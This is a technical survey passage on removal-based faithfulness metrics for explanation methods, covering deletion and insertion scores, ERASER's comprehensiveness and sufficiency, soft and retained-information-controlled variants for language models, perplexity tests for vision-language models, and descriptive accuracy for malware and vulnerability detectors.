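Wagner and colleagues used deletion in both senses, producing their maps with a version of the deletion game that sets individual pixels to grey and then grading them with the RISE deletion score. They got 0.064 on both networks, far below RISE's 0.108 and 0.098, and attributed the improvement to the fine detail in their maps. Their method also had an advantage on this test because it optimised for nearly the same goal. Both the search and the score reward greying a few pixels that make the class probability collapse.

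The search needed strong protection against artefacts. Without it, Wagner and colleagues could produce an "explanation" for a class that was not in the picture, such as a limousine in a photograph of a lizard, for all 1,000 images they tried. When they blocked any change that would activate a neuron more strongly than the original image had, the success rate fell to 0.2 per cent on VGG-16 and to zero on three other networks.

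In *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball*, Elliott, Law and Russell (2019) use the heading "Insertion/Deletion Game" for a section in which they compute only the RISE scores, without searching for a mask. In *REVEX*, a study of explanations for video classifiers, Gaya-Morey, Buades-Rubio and colleagues (2024) list three uses of the deletion and preservation games: finding the smallest mask that reaches a target score, measuring the area under the curve as Petsiuk and colleagues do, and measuring the average drop in the prediction after a single edit that alters the less relevant regions most. They preferred the area to the smallest mask because it needs no target score. *xAI-CV* (2025), a survey, credits Fong and Vedaldi with the gradual removal and insertion of pixels as a metric, although that procedure comes from *RISE*.

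A good mask may not give a good ranking. In *Why do These Match?*, the Mask method, which searches for the smallest salient region, produced the most compact maps but scored below other methods on deletion and insertion. Both scores also depend on how pixels outside that region are ranked, and a method that searches only for a minimal region is unlikely to order the rest of the image well.

Gaya-Morey and colleagues tested ten methods on three video networks, using blur as the replacement throughout, and their results also depended on the measure. Their video version of LIME had the best deletion and insertion scores on all three networks, but the video version of RISE had the best average drop, with 3.1 per cent against LIME's 20.5 per cent on one network. They suspected that average drop favours sparse maps, and they suggested correcting the deletion and insertion scores for each model's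 response to random changes.

### Blurring the map changes both scores

Elliott and colleagues search for a small change to the image that alters the predicted label, while penalising changes in the network's internal layers. Their saliency map is the size of the change at each pixel, which they can smooth with a Gaussian blur of width $\sigma$. On 5,000 ImageNet images, they found that blurring the map improved the RISE insertion score and worsened the deletion score. The last column of the table gives the insertion score minus the deletion score, a combined score proposed in *Poly-CAM*.

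| Map | Deletion | Insertion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elliott and colleagues, no blur | 0.07 | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Elliott and colleagues, $\sigma = 1$ | 0.09 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| Elliott and colleagues, $\sigma = 2.5$ | 0.11 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| Elliott and colleagues, $\sigma = 5$ | 0.12 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| RISE | 0.12 | 0.65 | 0.53 |

The first four rows use the same network, photographs and underlying attribution. Without blur, the method had the best deletion score, but the only competitor it beat on insertion was the plain gradient. With $\sigma = 5$, it tied for third place on insertion and lost its lead on deletion. Elliott and colleagues report that their method wins on deletion and is competitive on insertion, but these two results come from maps with different amounts of blur. The combined score barely changes between $\sigma = 1$ and $\sigma = 5$, so it does not show this trade-off.

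The likely reason is how the top-ranked pixels are arranged. In a sharp map they are scattered, so greying them damages the texture of the whole object. Restoring them to a blurred photograph produces only speckles, whereas restoring the top-ranked pixels of a smoothed map produces connected patches that the network can recognise.

*Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) found a similar pattern with DeepLift, an attribution method that compares a network's activations with those for a reference input. One way of smoothing its maps raised insertion by 2.14 per cent on average and deletion by 11.8 per cent. The paper suggests that some pixels count for more than their neighbours because of how the network shrinks the image between layers. If so, the unsmoothed map was more accurate, and only the deletion score reflected this. Another smoothing variant worsened both scores, lowering insertion by 7.02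 per cent and raising deletion by 44.2 per cent.

Elliott and colleagues also included a map that does not use the classifier. It marks the pixels that differ most between a photograph and a blurred copy of it, which are mostly edges and fine texture. This map scored 0.14 on deletion and 0.59 on insertion. The plain gradient scored 0.19 and 0.51, and deconvolution scored 0.21 and 0.56, so both did worse than this map on both measures.

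## Removing words and tokens: comprehensiveness, sufficiency and language models

Within a year, Arras, Horn and colleagues (2016) adapted the region-perturbation test to text. In *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP*, they removed words instead of image regions and measured how well a network could still classify documents by topic. Three of the five researchers had also worked on the region-perturbation paper, and the team again compared LRP with sensitivity analysis.

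### Deleting words from newsgroup posts

The documents came from 20 Newsgroups, a collection of internet discussion posts in twenty categories. The network turned each word into an embedding, a vector of 300 numbers that places words with similar uses close together. It then applied filters to two neighbouring words at a time. It classified 80.19 per cent of the test posts correctly.

Both attribution methods score each of the 300 numbers in a word's vector, so Arras and colleagues had to combine these scores into one per word. For LRP, they added up the scores. For sensitivity analysis, they added up the squared gradients, so the total is never negative.

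They used the 4,963 test posts with at least 100 words and deleted words by setting their vectors to zero. They recorded the share of posts that the network classified correctly, not the class score.

They tested correctly classified and misclassified posts separately. In a pooled test, posts that a deletion corrected would cancel out posts that it caused the network to misclassify. For the correctly classified posts, accuracy starts at 100 per cent and can only fall, so they deleted the words with the highest scores for the true category first. For the misclassified posts, accuracy starts at zero and can only rise. They deleted the lowest-scoring words first in these posts, because a good ranking should put the words that caused the error at the bottom.

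LRP gave the steepest fall on the correctly classified posts and the steepest rise on the misclassified ones. Sensitivity analysis clearly beat random order on the first group but did worse than random on the second. As with images, its scores have no sign, so the words it ranks lowest are those that hardly affect the output. The second test therefore suits methods with signed scores.

*What is Relevant in a Text Document?* (2016), a longer paper from the same group, adds a test that doesn't need negative scores. For the wrongly classified posts, it computes each word's attribution for the category the network chose by mistake, then deletes the words that most support that category. Deleting the words LRP scored highest again raised accuracy the most.

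The same paper compares networks whose filters cover one, two or three words. Removing the top-ranked words reduced accuracy faster in the networks with wider filters, probably because deleting a word also makes its neighbours harder to interpret. The paper leaves an older word-counting classifier out of the test because removing a word from a list of counts differs from zeroing a vector.

*Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis* (2017) repeated the first two tests on a network that reads a sentence in both directions and judges its sentiment. Sensitivity analysis again did worse than random order on the sentences the network got wrong.

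### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

The terms "comprehensiveness" and "sufficiency", now common for text, come from the benchmark *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019). It collects seven datasets in which people marked the passages, called rationales, that support the right answer. Overlap with these human rationales measures only plausibility, so *ERASER* adds two removal tests for faithfulness.

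Let $m(x)_j$ be the probability that the model gives to its predicted class $j$ for the text $x$. Let $r$ be the rationale and $x \setminus r$ the text without it. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j,$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j.$$

Comprehensiveness is the drop in the predicted class's probability when the rationale is removed from the input, so a higher value is better. Sufficiency is the drop when only the rationale is kept, so a lower value is better, although the name suggests the opposite.

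An attribution scores every token (a word or part of a word that the model handles as one unit), so the tester has to decide how many of the top tokens count as the rationale. Testers usually try several percentages and average the results. Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, follow DeYoung and colleagues in doing this and use the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent. The average is called AOPC, as it is for images. The number of tokens in each percentage depends on the length of the text. One per cent is about 48 tokens in an ERASER dataset whose documents average 4,761 tokens, but less than one token in another whose documents average 16.

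In an example with illustrative numbers, a sentiment model rates the sentence "Slow at first but the second half is quite wonderful" positive with probability 0.90. An attribution ranks "wonderful" first, then "but", "quite", "half" and "second". The example uses only three shares because the sentence has ten words.

| Share | Words in the rationale | Probability without them | Comprehensiveness | Probability from them alone | Sufficiency |
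|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | wonderful | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| 20% | wonderful, but | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.87 | 0.03 |
| 50% | wonderful, but, quite, half, second | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| Average | | | 0.57 | | 0.03 |

An attribution that ranked "slow" first would score badly on both measures. Removing "slow" might raise the probability to 0.97, giving a comprehensiveness of −0.07, and keeping only "slow" might lower it to 0.05, giving a sufficiency of 0.85.

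The two measures can give conflicting results when a text repeats itself. If a review calls a film both "wonderful" and "superb", a rationale with only one of these words has good sufficiency but poor comprehensiveness, for the same reason that the deletion and preservation games select different inputs for $\max(x_1, x_2)$. Salesforce, where three of the benchmark's designers worked, describes sufficiency on its *ERASER* page as the extent to which the model "actually used" the rationale. The formula measures only whether the model would make the same prediction from those words alone.

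Raw values also depend on how the model treats an empty text. Zhao and Aletras therefore use normalised versions from earlier work. If $d_0$ is the drop in probability when every token is zero, their formulas simplify to

$$\mathrm{NC} = \frac{\max(0,\ \text{comprehensiveness})}{d_0}, \qquad \mathrm{NS} = 1 - \frac{\max(0,\ \text{sufficiency})}{d_0}.$$

High values are now good for both. If the all-zero sentence in the example gives 0.50, then $d_0$ is 0.40, and the rationale "wonderful" has an NS of 0.875 and an NC of 1.25. NC exceeds 1 whenever removing the rationale lowers the predicted probability more than removing the whole text does. It can become very large if the predicted probability is almost as high for an empty text as for the real one.

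DeYoung and colleagues presented their metrics as a starting point and called the measurement of faithfulness an open question.

### Deleting, masking and zeroing a token

Removing a token can mean three different things, and each leaves the model with a different input.

Deleting the token moves later tokens to earlier positions and makes the words on either side of it adjacent. The result can be a fluent sentence with a different meaning. For example, deleting "not" from "the film is not bad" leaves an ordinary negative review, so the output may change because of the new meaning.

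Masking replaces a token with a special placeholder, which keeps the input the same length. Models such as BERT learn to fill in these placeholders during pretraining, but classifiers built on BERT are usually fine-tuned without them. Most generative models have no mask token.

Zeroing replaces the token's embedding with zeros but keeps its position. This was fairly harmless for the newsgroup network, because words outside its vocabulary already had zero vectors. Deleting one of those words therefore changed nothing, so *What is Relevant in a Text Document?* includes a second random control that skips them. The two controls gave almost the same curves. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, other tokens can still attend to a zeroed position, so zeroing doesn't entirely remove the token from the computation.

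All three can produce an input unlike the training data.

### Removing part of a token

Zhao and Aletras's second objection to removing whole tokens was that it ignores how an attribution ranks the words within a rationale. If two attributions both choose "like" and "movie" as the top two words but rank them in opposite order, a two-word rationale gives both the same comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

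Their soft versions remove only part of each token's embedding, in proportion to its score. For a token with embedding $\mathbf{x}_i$ and a score $a_i$ between 0 and 1, they compute

$$\mathbf{x}'_i = \mathbf{x}_i \odot \mathbf{e}_i, \qquad \mathbf{e}_i \sim \mathrm{Bernoulli}(q).$$

The mask $\mathbf{e}_i$ is a row of random ones and zeros, and $q$ is the probability of keeping each number in the token's embedding. Soft sufficiency uses $q = a_i$, so important tokens stay mostly intact. Soft comprehensiveness uses $q = 1 - a_i$, so important tokens lose the most numbers. If an embedding has 100 numbers and the token scores 0.8, soft sufficiency keeps about 80 of them and soft comprehensiveness keeps about 20. Both metrics apply a mask to every token, so there is no need to choose a rationale length.

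Zhao and Aletras compared the tests themselves by their diagnosticity, the share of cases in which a test rates a real attribution above random scores for the same text. Chance level is 0.5. They tried five attribution methods on four text-classification datasets, with classifiers built on BERT and two related models.

| Test | Whole tokens | Soft version |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness (normalised) | 0.394 | 0.529 |
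| Sufficiency (normalised) | 0.349 | 0.462 |

The soft versions scored higher in 16 of 18 comparisons, but three of the four averages are below chance and the fourth is barely above it. Ties may partly explain these low averages. Both formulas cut off at zero, so a real and a random attribution can easily get the same score, and the calculation counts only strict wins. Some of the attributions may also have been no better than random on these models. Diagnosticity cannot test this possibility because it is based on the assumption that they were better.

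The best method also depended on the test. DeepLift had the highest diagnosticity of the five methods under soft comprehensiveness (0.561) but the second lowest under ordinary comprehensiveness (0.372).

### Generative language models and the amount of text kept

At each step, a generative model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary rather than to a fixed set of classes, and an attribution explains one such step. Zhao and Shan adapted the soft tests to this setting in 2024 by comparing the whole probability distribution before and after the removal. They measure the change with the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap, and divide the result by the change that an all-zero input causes.

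Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a flaw in these tests. In their formulation, the sufficiency test keeps each token's whole embedding with a probability equal to the token's score. A method that gives higher scores on average therefore keeps more of the text and looks more sufficient. They demonstrated this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on IMDb film reviews.

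| Attribution | Tokens kept on average | Soft sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM (their own method) | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 |
| Integrated Gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| DeepLift | 20 | 0.087 |
| Gradient | 21 | 0.087 |
| Gradient times input | 19 | 0.086 |
| Attention weights | 17 | 0.052 |
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |

Random scores came second, ahead of every established method. The model's attention weights show how strongly each position draws on the others, and Value Zeroing measures the effect of setting a token's internal representation to zero.

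The remedy is to make every method keep the same amount. Huang and Chan raise all of a method's scores to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that their average equals a target $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi.$$

Scores of 0.81, 0.25 and 0.04 keep 1.1 of three tokens on average. With $\alpha = 0.5$ they become 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, which keep 1.6 tokens on average and rank the tokens in the same order. The researchers repeat the test for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95, with 15 random draws at each, and report the area under the resulting curve. They call the corrected tests π-Soft-NS and π-Soft-NC.

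They applied both to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, two open models from 2024, on three classification and two text-generation datasets. For classification, they explained the label word. For longer outputs, they ran the test at every fifth generated token and averaged the results.

With the amount of text fixed, random scores had the worst average sufficiency on both models, as they should. No method was clearly best. Grad-ELLM had the highest average comprehensiveness on both models, 0.919 on the first and 0.520 on the second, but there are good reasons to discount this lead. On the second model, the runner-up scored 0.517. On the first, the lead comes from a single dataset of yes-or-no questions, BoolQ, where the normalisation pushed every score far above 1 and Grad-ELLM got 2.398. Over the other four datasets, Grad-ELLM averages 0.55, while Value Zeroing and attention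 weights average 0.57. Huang and Chan also used the same tests to tune the number of layers Grad-ELLM combines for each dataset and model, whereas most competing methods ran on default settings.

Random scores beat some of the real methods on comprehensiveness. On one model they beat attention weights, Value Zeroing and ReAGent, a method that replaces tokens with the help of a second language model. On the other they beat the gradient and gradient times input. On the much larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct they beat three of the seven real methods. Huang and Chan report that most methods beat random scores only when $\pi$ is above about 0.5. They leave open whether the models need that much context or the attributions rank the top tokens badly.

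The finding is also relevant to the diagnosticity results. Zhao and Aletras compared real attributions with random ones without equalising the average score, so differences in how much text remained may have influenced which was rated more faithful.

Removing tokens also changes a transformer's attention weights on the remaining words, so the output can change for that reason as well as from the loss of the tokens. Huang and Chan separate the two effects with a second protocol that stores the attention weights from the intact text and reuses them on the altered text. Several methods consistently beat raw attention weights under this protocol, which suggests that models attend to some words that contribute little to the output.

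For the classification datasets they also ran ordinary deletion and insertion, removing or restoring 5 per cent of the tokens per step. They recorded how often the predicted label flipped, rather than the class probability, so a high area under the curve is good for deletion and a low one is good for insertion, the reverse of the usual reading. On Llama, random order averaged 0.231 on deletion, and the best method, Value Zeroing, reached 0.286. The test needs the model to keep answering with a single label word even when parts of the text are missing, so for Llama they added the marker that opens the assistant's turn to the end of the prompt.

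### Perplexity for models that describe images

Vision-language models take an image and a question and write an answer. Covering part of the image may change "a coucal" to "a bird", which is vaguer but still true, so counting right and wrong answers doesn't work well. To avoid judging new text, *DEX-AR* (Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues, 2026) keeps one reference answer fixed and measures how low a probability the model assigns it as pixels are removed.

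Their measure is perplexity. For a reference answer of $T$ tokens $y_1, \ldots, y_T$ and an image $\mathcal{I}$,

$$\mathrm{PPL}(y \mid \mathcal{I}) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, \mathcal{I})\right).$$

If the model gives every token a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2, and at 0.25 it is 4. The test replaces the most important 10 per cent of pixels with the dataset's mean value, then the most important 20 per cent, and so on up to 90. At each step it divides the perplexity by the perplexity for the intact image. The score is the area under the curve of this ratio against the percentage of pixels replaced.

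Perplexity rises as the model loses confidence, so a good map gives a high area under the curve when the highest-ranked pixels are removed first and a low area when the lowest-ranked are removed first. With the RISE deletion score, by contrast, low is good when the highest-ranked pixels are removed first. Bousselham and colleagues also report an insertion test that starts from a heavily blurred image, for which a low area is good.

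The appendix divides one perplexity by the other, as described above, but the formula in the main text takes the exponential of each perplexity before dividing. If perplexity doubles from 2 to 4, the first version gives 2 and the second about 7.4. Anyone replicating the work independently would first have to settle which version to use.

The researchers tested their own attribution method, DEX-AR, and up to eight others on 5,000 ImageNet photographs and 1,000 questions about images from the VQAv2 dataset. The table lists the areas for removing the highest-ranked pixels first.

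| Model | ImageNet: DEX-AR | ImageNet: best other method | VQAv2: DEX-AR | VQAv2: best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 2.31 | 2.17 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| BakLLaVA | 18.10 | 13.50 | 1.13 | 1.09 |
| PaliGemma | 2.71 | 1.86 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Florence-2 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The curve runs from 0 to 90 per cent, so a model whose perplexity never changed would get an area of 0.9. Most of the VQAv2 scores are only slightly higher, so removing the supposedly important pixels hardly made the reference answers harder to predict, perhaps because the models could guess many of them from the question. With Florence-2, the ImageNet scores are below 0.9, so covering those pixels made the reference answer slightly easier to predict on average. The methods differ clearly only on ImageNet with the other three models.

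The BakLLaVA results also show why the reverse order matters. Integrated Gradients had the second-best area, 13.50, but removing its lowest-ranked pixels first gave 12.77. The model's confidence fell by a similar amount either way, so the ranking carried little information. For DEX-AR, the two areas were much further apart, at 18.10 and 2.48. The comparison did not include a random order, which would have shown more directly how informative each ranking was.

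DEX-AR builds its map from the words the model generates, but the test scores a fixed reference answer, so the map and the score can refer to different answers. Bousselham and colleagues note that these models rarely produce ImageNet's exact class names. If a model writes "a bird" and the reference is "coucal", the map explains "a bird", but the perplexity is computed for "coucal".

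## Descriptive accuracy in computer security

Security researchers apply the same kind of removal test to malware detectors and call it descriptive accuracy. The term also has a broader meaning that doesn't involve removing features.

### One term with two meanings

Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, separate two sources of error. A model may poorly approximate the relationships in the data (low predictive accuracy), and an interpretation may misdescribe what the model has learned (low descriptive accuracy). Descriptive accuracy in this sense is a property of any interpretation, where higher is better, and is close to what Jacovi and Goldberg call faithfulness. Murdoch and colleagues give no formula for it, but they expect it to be high for simple models, whose workings are easy to read, and lower for deep networks.

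Other researchers have kept this broad meaning. *Impact of Accuracy on Model Interpretations* (2020) divides descriptive accuracy into trueness and stability, and *Achieving descriptive accuracy in explanations via argumentation* proposes three formal versions of it. *Two-step pragmatic subgroup discovery for heterogeneous treatment effects analyses*, a paper on medical statistics, applies the term to summaries of how a treatment's effect varies between patients.

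Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, use the same term for a removal test:

$$\mathrm{DA}_k(x, f_N) = f_N(x \mid x_1 = 0, \ldots, x_k = 0)_c$$

Here $x$ is the sample, $f_N$ is the network, $c$ is the class the network originally predicted, and $x_1, \ldots, x_k$ are the $k$ features that the attribution ranks highest. Descriptive accuracy is the score for class $c$ after these features are removed, so a lower value means a better explanation, despite the name. Plotting this score against $k$ gives the perturbation curve for most relevant first. Warnecke and colleagues cite the paper that introduced LRP for its attribution method, but not for its pixel-flipping test.

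### Four systems and what removal means in each

Warnecke and colleagues rebuilt four security systems from earlier research. Their versions classified between 90.8 and 99.4 per cent of the test samples correctly.

| System | Task | Input | How a feature is removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin+ | Detect Android malware | Thousands of properties of an app, such as its permissions and network addresses | Set to 0 |
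| Mimicus+ | Detect malicious PDF files | 135 properties of the document, such as whether it contains JavaScript | Set to 0 |
| DAMD | Detect Android malware | The app's bytecode instructions, up to about 520,000 of them | Replace with a no-op, an instruction that does nothing |
| VulDeePecker | Find vulnerabilities in C and C++ code | Code snippets of 50 tokens | Replace the token's embedding with zeros |

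The zeros in the formula therefore stand for whatever each system uses as a blank. The no-op and the zero embedding both leave everything else in its original position.

The researchers compared six attribution methods. The gradient, Integrated Gradients and LRP use the network's internal parameters. LIME, SHAP and LEMNA (a method designed for security) need only the network's outputs for randomly altered copies of the sample. The table shows the area under the descriptive accuracy curve, where lower is better.

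| System | Integrated Gradients | LRP | Gradient | LIME | LEMNA | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin+ | 0.446 | 0.474 | 0.472 | 0.580 | 0.656 | 0.891 |
| Mimicus+ | 0.206 | 0.213 | 0.213 | 0.257 | 0.405 | 0.565 |
| DAMD | 0.499 | 0.504 | 0.858 | 0.919 | 0.983 | 0.966 |
| VulDeePecker | 0.574 | 0.625 | 0.856 | 0.571 | 0.764 | 0.869 |

Integrated Gradients had the lowest area on three systems. On VulDeePecker, LIME's area was 0.003 lower, a negligible difference. Warnecke and colleagues recommend Integrated Gradients and LRP for security systems, and LIME when the network's parameters are unavailable.

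The table has no column for random order, so it doesn't show whether the weaker methods did better than chance. The DAMD results suggest that they may not have. Warnecke and colleagues ran each method several times on the same apps and compared the 50 highest-ranked instructions. On average, two runs shared 4 per cent of these instructions for LIME, 1.6 per cent for LEMNA and 0.7 per cent for SHAP. Rankings that change almost completely from run to run are probably close to random, so random order may have given roughly the same areas as these methods did, 0.919 to 0.983. LIME and LEMNA used only 500 altered copies per sample, which is very few for an app with hundreds of thousands of instructions.

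SHAP's poor result on Drebin+ may have a related cause. For one benign app, SHAP gave every feature a score of zero, so there was no ranking to test. SHAP and the other two output-based methods work only if the classifier puts some of the altered copies in the opposite class, and random changes rarely make a benign app look malicious. Warnecke and colleagues estimate that this problem affects more than 65 per cent of the Drebin+ samples.

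"Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security" presents descriptive accuracy as a way to choose between conflicting explanations. In one code snippet with a buffer overflow, Integrated Gradients highlighted a call to `wmemset`, while LIME highlighted a call to `memmove` and scored `wmemset` as evidence against a vulnerability. Descriptive accuracy could decide between the two explanations for this snippet, but the averages can't show which method is generally right about VulDeePecker, because the areas under the two methods' curves are almost the same. All six methods also disagreed about the ten most important tokens on this system. Two quite different rankings can lower the score equally fast when tokens interact, as the inputs do in $\min(x_1, x_2)$.

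An attribution can have a low area even if the features it highlights have nothing to do with security. Warnecke and colleagues found features in all four datasets that strongly influenced the predictions but were unrelated to the task. Mimicus+ relied partly on the number of trailer sections in a PDF, and VulDeePecker partly on semicolons and brackets. An attribution that ranks these features highly may be faithful to the model, just as a map that highlights the snow is faithful to the wolf classifier.

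### Why the test comes with a measure of sparsity

A person can look at a whole saliency map at once, but a security analyst can't check thousands of permissions or instructions. Warnecke and colleagues therefore also measure descriptive sparsity, which is high when most features have scores close to zero. They scale an attribution's scores to lie between −1 and 1, make a normalised histogram $h$ of them and compute the mass around zero (MAZ):

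$$\mathrm{MAZ}(r) = \int_{-r}^{r} h(x)\, dx, \qquad r \in [0, 1].$$

This is the share of features whose scores lie within $r$ of zero. For a sparse attribution, this share rises steeply at small $r$, so a larger area under the curve means a sparser attribution.

Descriptive accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, and sparsity depends only on their sizes. Suppose two attributions rank ten features in the same order. The first gives the top feature a score of 1 and the others 0.1 or less, while the second gives scores that fall evenly from 1 to 0.55. Both have the same descriptive accuracy, but $\mathrm{MAZ}(0.2)$ is 0.9 for the first and 0 for the second. In practice, for one malicious app in the DAMD data, 14 instructions had a scaled score above 0.2 under LRP, and 2,048 did under LEMNA.

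Integrated Gradients was the sparsest method on all four systems, with areas of 0.847, 0.858, 0.999 and 0.839, but LRP and the gradient came within 0.002 of it on Drebin+ and Mimicus+. Sparsity is also easy to increase artificially. Squaring every scaled score while keeping its sign makes an attribution look sparser because the scores move closer to zero, but descriptive accuracy stays the same because the ranking doesn't change.

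Sparsity is useful only if the few highlighted features are the right ones. *False Sense of Security* (2023), which studies classifiers that detect malware-generated domain names, therefore multiplies the sparsity score by one minus a fidelity score. A variant of LRP gave the sparsest explanations, but Integrated Gradients had the best combined score.

Shreekumar, Syu and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications*, found a similar conflict on five datasets covering malware, phishing and network attacks. They compared nine established explanation methods with XSEC, their own classifier, which produces an explanation along with each prediction. LEMNA was the sparsest method on all three datasets where it could run, but generally less faithful than XSEC. Occlusion was among the three least sparse methods on four of the five datasets, but it did best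 when the researchers altered the top-ranked features. This is unsurprising because occlusion scores each feature by altering it and measuring the effect.

*Evaluating explainable AI for deep learning-based network intrusion detection system alert classification* (2025) uses a different kind of faithfulness test, faithfulness correlation, in which the sizes of the scores also matter. The test replaces random sets of features with baseline values and measures how closely the sum of the replaced features' scores correlates with the change in the output. Squaring the scores would usually change the result.

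### Evidence from features that are absent

Many features in security data are binary. An Android app either requests permission to send text messages or it doesn't, and Drebin+ represents this as 1 or 0. Setting a feature to 0 removes a permission that the app requests, but changes nothing if the permission is already missing. The test therefore can't measure how much the absence of a feature contributed to a prediction.

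A simplified detector could compute its score for "benign" as $0.9 - 0.6s - 0.2p$, where $s$ is 1 if the app can send text messages and $p$ is 1 if it can read the phone's state. An app with neither permission gets 0.9. The missing text-message permission is the strongest evidence that the app is harmless, but zeroing the two features in any order leaves the score at 0.9 because both are already 0. Changing $s$ from 0 to 1 would reveal the evidence by lowering the score to 0.3.

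Pixel flipping can test this kind of evidence because Bach and colleagues coded white as −1 and black as 1, so multiplying a blank pixel by −1 turns it black. For features coded as 0 and 1, multiplying by −1 leaves an absent feature at 0. The equivalent operation for these features is to replace $x$ with $1 - x$.

JavaScript appears in 88 per cent of the malicious PDF files and only 6 per cent of the benign ones, so its absence is a strong sign that a file is harmless. Descriptive accuracy can't show whether Mimicus+ uses that sign, because the test removes features by setting them to zero and a missing feature is already zero. An attribution that ranked the missing JavaScript first would get a worse result, because its first removal would have no effect. Integrated Gradients with an all-zero baseline avoids this penalty because it gives every absent feature a score of zero.

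Warnecke and colleagues report that setting malicious features to zero changes the classification to benign, but setting benign features to zero usually doesn't change the prediction. They explain that a few features make a sample malicious, while a great many can make it benign. Evidence from absent features may be another reason. Either way, the score for a benign sample may stay high however the features are ranked, and the table of areas doesn't report benign and malicious samples separately.

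Shreekumar and colleagues' tests can detect some of this evidence. Their feature deduction test, which they compare to MoRF, randomizes the values of the top-ranked features, which can turn an absent feature into a present one, and counts how many samples keep their original label. Their feature augmentation test copies one sample's top-ranked features into a sample from another class and checks whether the second sample takes on the first sample's label. If "no JavaScript" is among the features copied from a benign PDF into a malicious one, the malicious file loses its JavaScript entry, and the test shows whether this helps make it look benign.

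### Network traffic and accuracy that barely falls

In *A Comparative Analysis of DNN-based White-Box Explainable AI Methods in Network Security*, Arreche and Abdallah (2025) applied Warnecke and colleagues' criteria to systems that detect attacks in network traffic. They tested LRP, Integrated Gradients and DeepLift with neural networks on three datasets: NSL-KDD (41 features), CICIDS-2017 (78 features) and RoEduNet-SIMARGL2021 (29 features).

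Arreche and Abdallah change the descriptive accuracy test in three ways. They use one feature ranking for the whole dataset, so they remove the same features from every sample. They record the share of samples classified correctly instead of the score for the originally predicted class. They also describe training the model without the removed features, whereas Warnecke and colleagues leave the network unchanged.

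On RoEduNet-SIMARGL2021, removing the features that LRP or Integrated Gradients ranked highest lowered accuracy from about 0.7 to 0.3. On CICIDS-2017, accuracy fell only from about 0.85 to 0.79 with the rankings from Integrated Gradients and DeepLift, and it stayed level or rose with those from LRP. Arreche and Abdallah nevertheless list LRP among the best performers for descriptive accuracy on CICIDS-2017.

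They suggest that all features may contribute almost equally to the predictions. They also suggest overfitting, since the dataset has far more features than classes, and hidden relationships among the features that keep accuracy high. Equal contributions fit poorly with their sparsity results, in which LRP concentrated its scores for CICIDS-2017 on a few features. Relationships among the features are a more convincing explanation. For example, the dataset includes both the standard deviation of packet length and its square, the variance, so a model trained without one can get the same information from the other.

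The way Arreche and Abdallah built the rankings may also have contributed. For LRP and Integrated Gradients, they added up each feature's scores over many samples. If a feature counts strongly for the predicted class in some samples and strongly against it in others, its scores can cancel out and leave it near the bottom of the ranking. Accuracy may also be unable to fall far, because a model that labels everything normal will still be right most of the time if most of the traffic in a dataset is normal. Arreche and Abdallah do not plot how far accuracy falls on CICIDS-2017 when features are removed in random order, which would have given a baseline for comparison.

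## How the names and formulas relate

Wang and Wang (*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, 2022) treat deletion, insertion, word deletion and several other removal tests as variations of pixel flipping. The variations come from changing six settings: the order, the starting input, the replacement value, the output recorded, the summary, and whether a high or a low result is good.

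The names don't reliably indicate these settings. Bach and colleagues reversed the sign of each pixel, but *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) describes pixel flipping as setting pixels to zero or to random values, and Samek and colleagues used inpainting. *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* (Maeß, Montavon and colleagues, 2025) allows any placeholder value and reports the area under the curve, so its version of pixel flipping has the same form as the deletion score. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2018) calls this area selectivity.

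*Towards Symbolic XAI* (Schnake, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, 2024) uses the name "input flipping" for four tests, which remove or insert features in either order. *OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Krishna and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark for explanations of models that use tabular data, includes two related scores. The prediction gap on important features (PGI) adds random noise to the $k$ highest-ranked features and measures how much the predicted probability changes. The prediction gap on unimportant features (PGU) does the same for all the other features.

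| Test | Order | Starting input | Replacement value | Output recorded | Summary | Better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel flipping (original) | Most relevant first | Intact image | Pixel times −1 | Class prediction | Curve | Faster fall |
| Region perturbation | Most relevant first | Intact image | Random noise | Class score | AOPC | Higher |
| Word deletion | Most relevant first | Correctly classified text | Zero vector | Accuracy | Curve | Faster fall |
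| Selectivity | Most relevant first | Intact input | Varies | Class score | AUC | Lower |
| Deletion | Most relevant first | Intact image | 0 (grey) | Class probability | AUC | Lower |
| Insertion | Most relevant restored first | Blurred image | Blur | Class probability | AUC | Higher |
| Comprehensiveness | Top share removed | Intact text | Token deleted | Class probability | Average drop | Higher |
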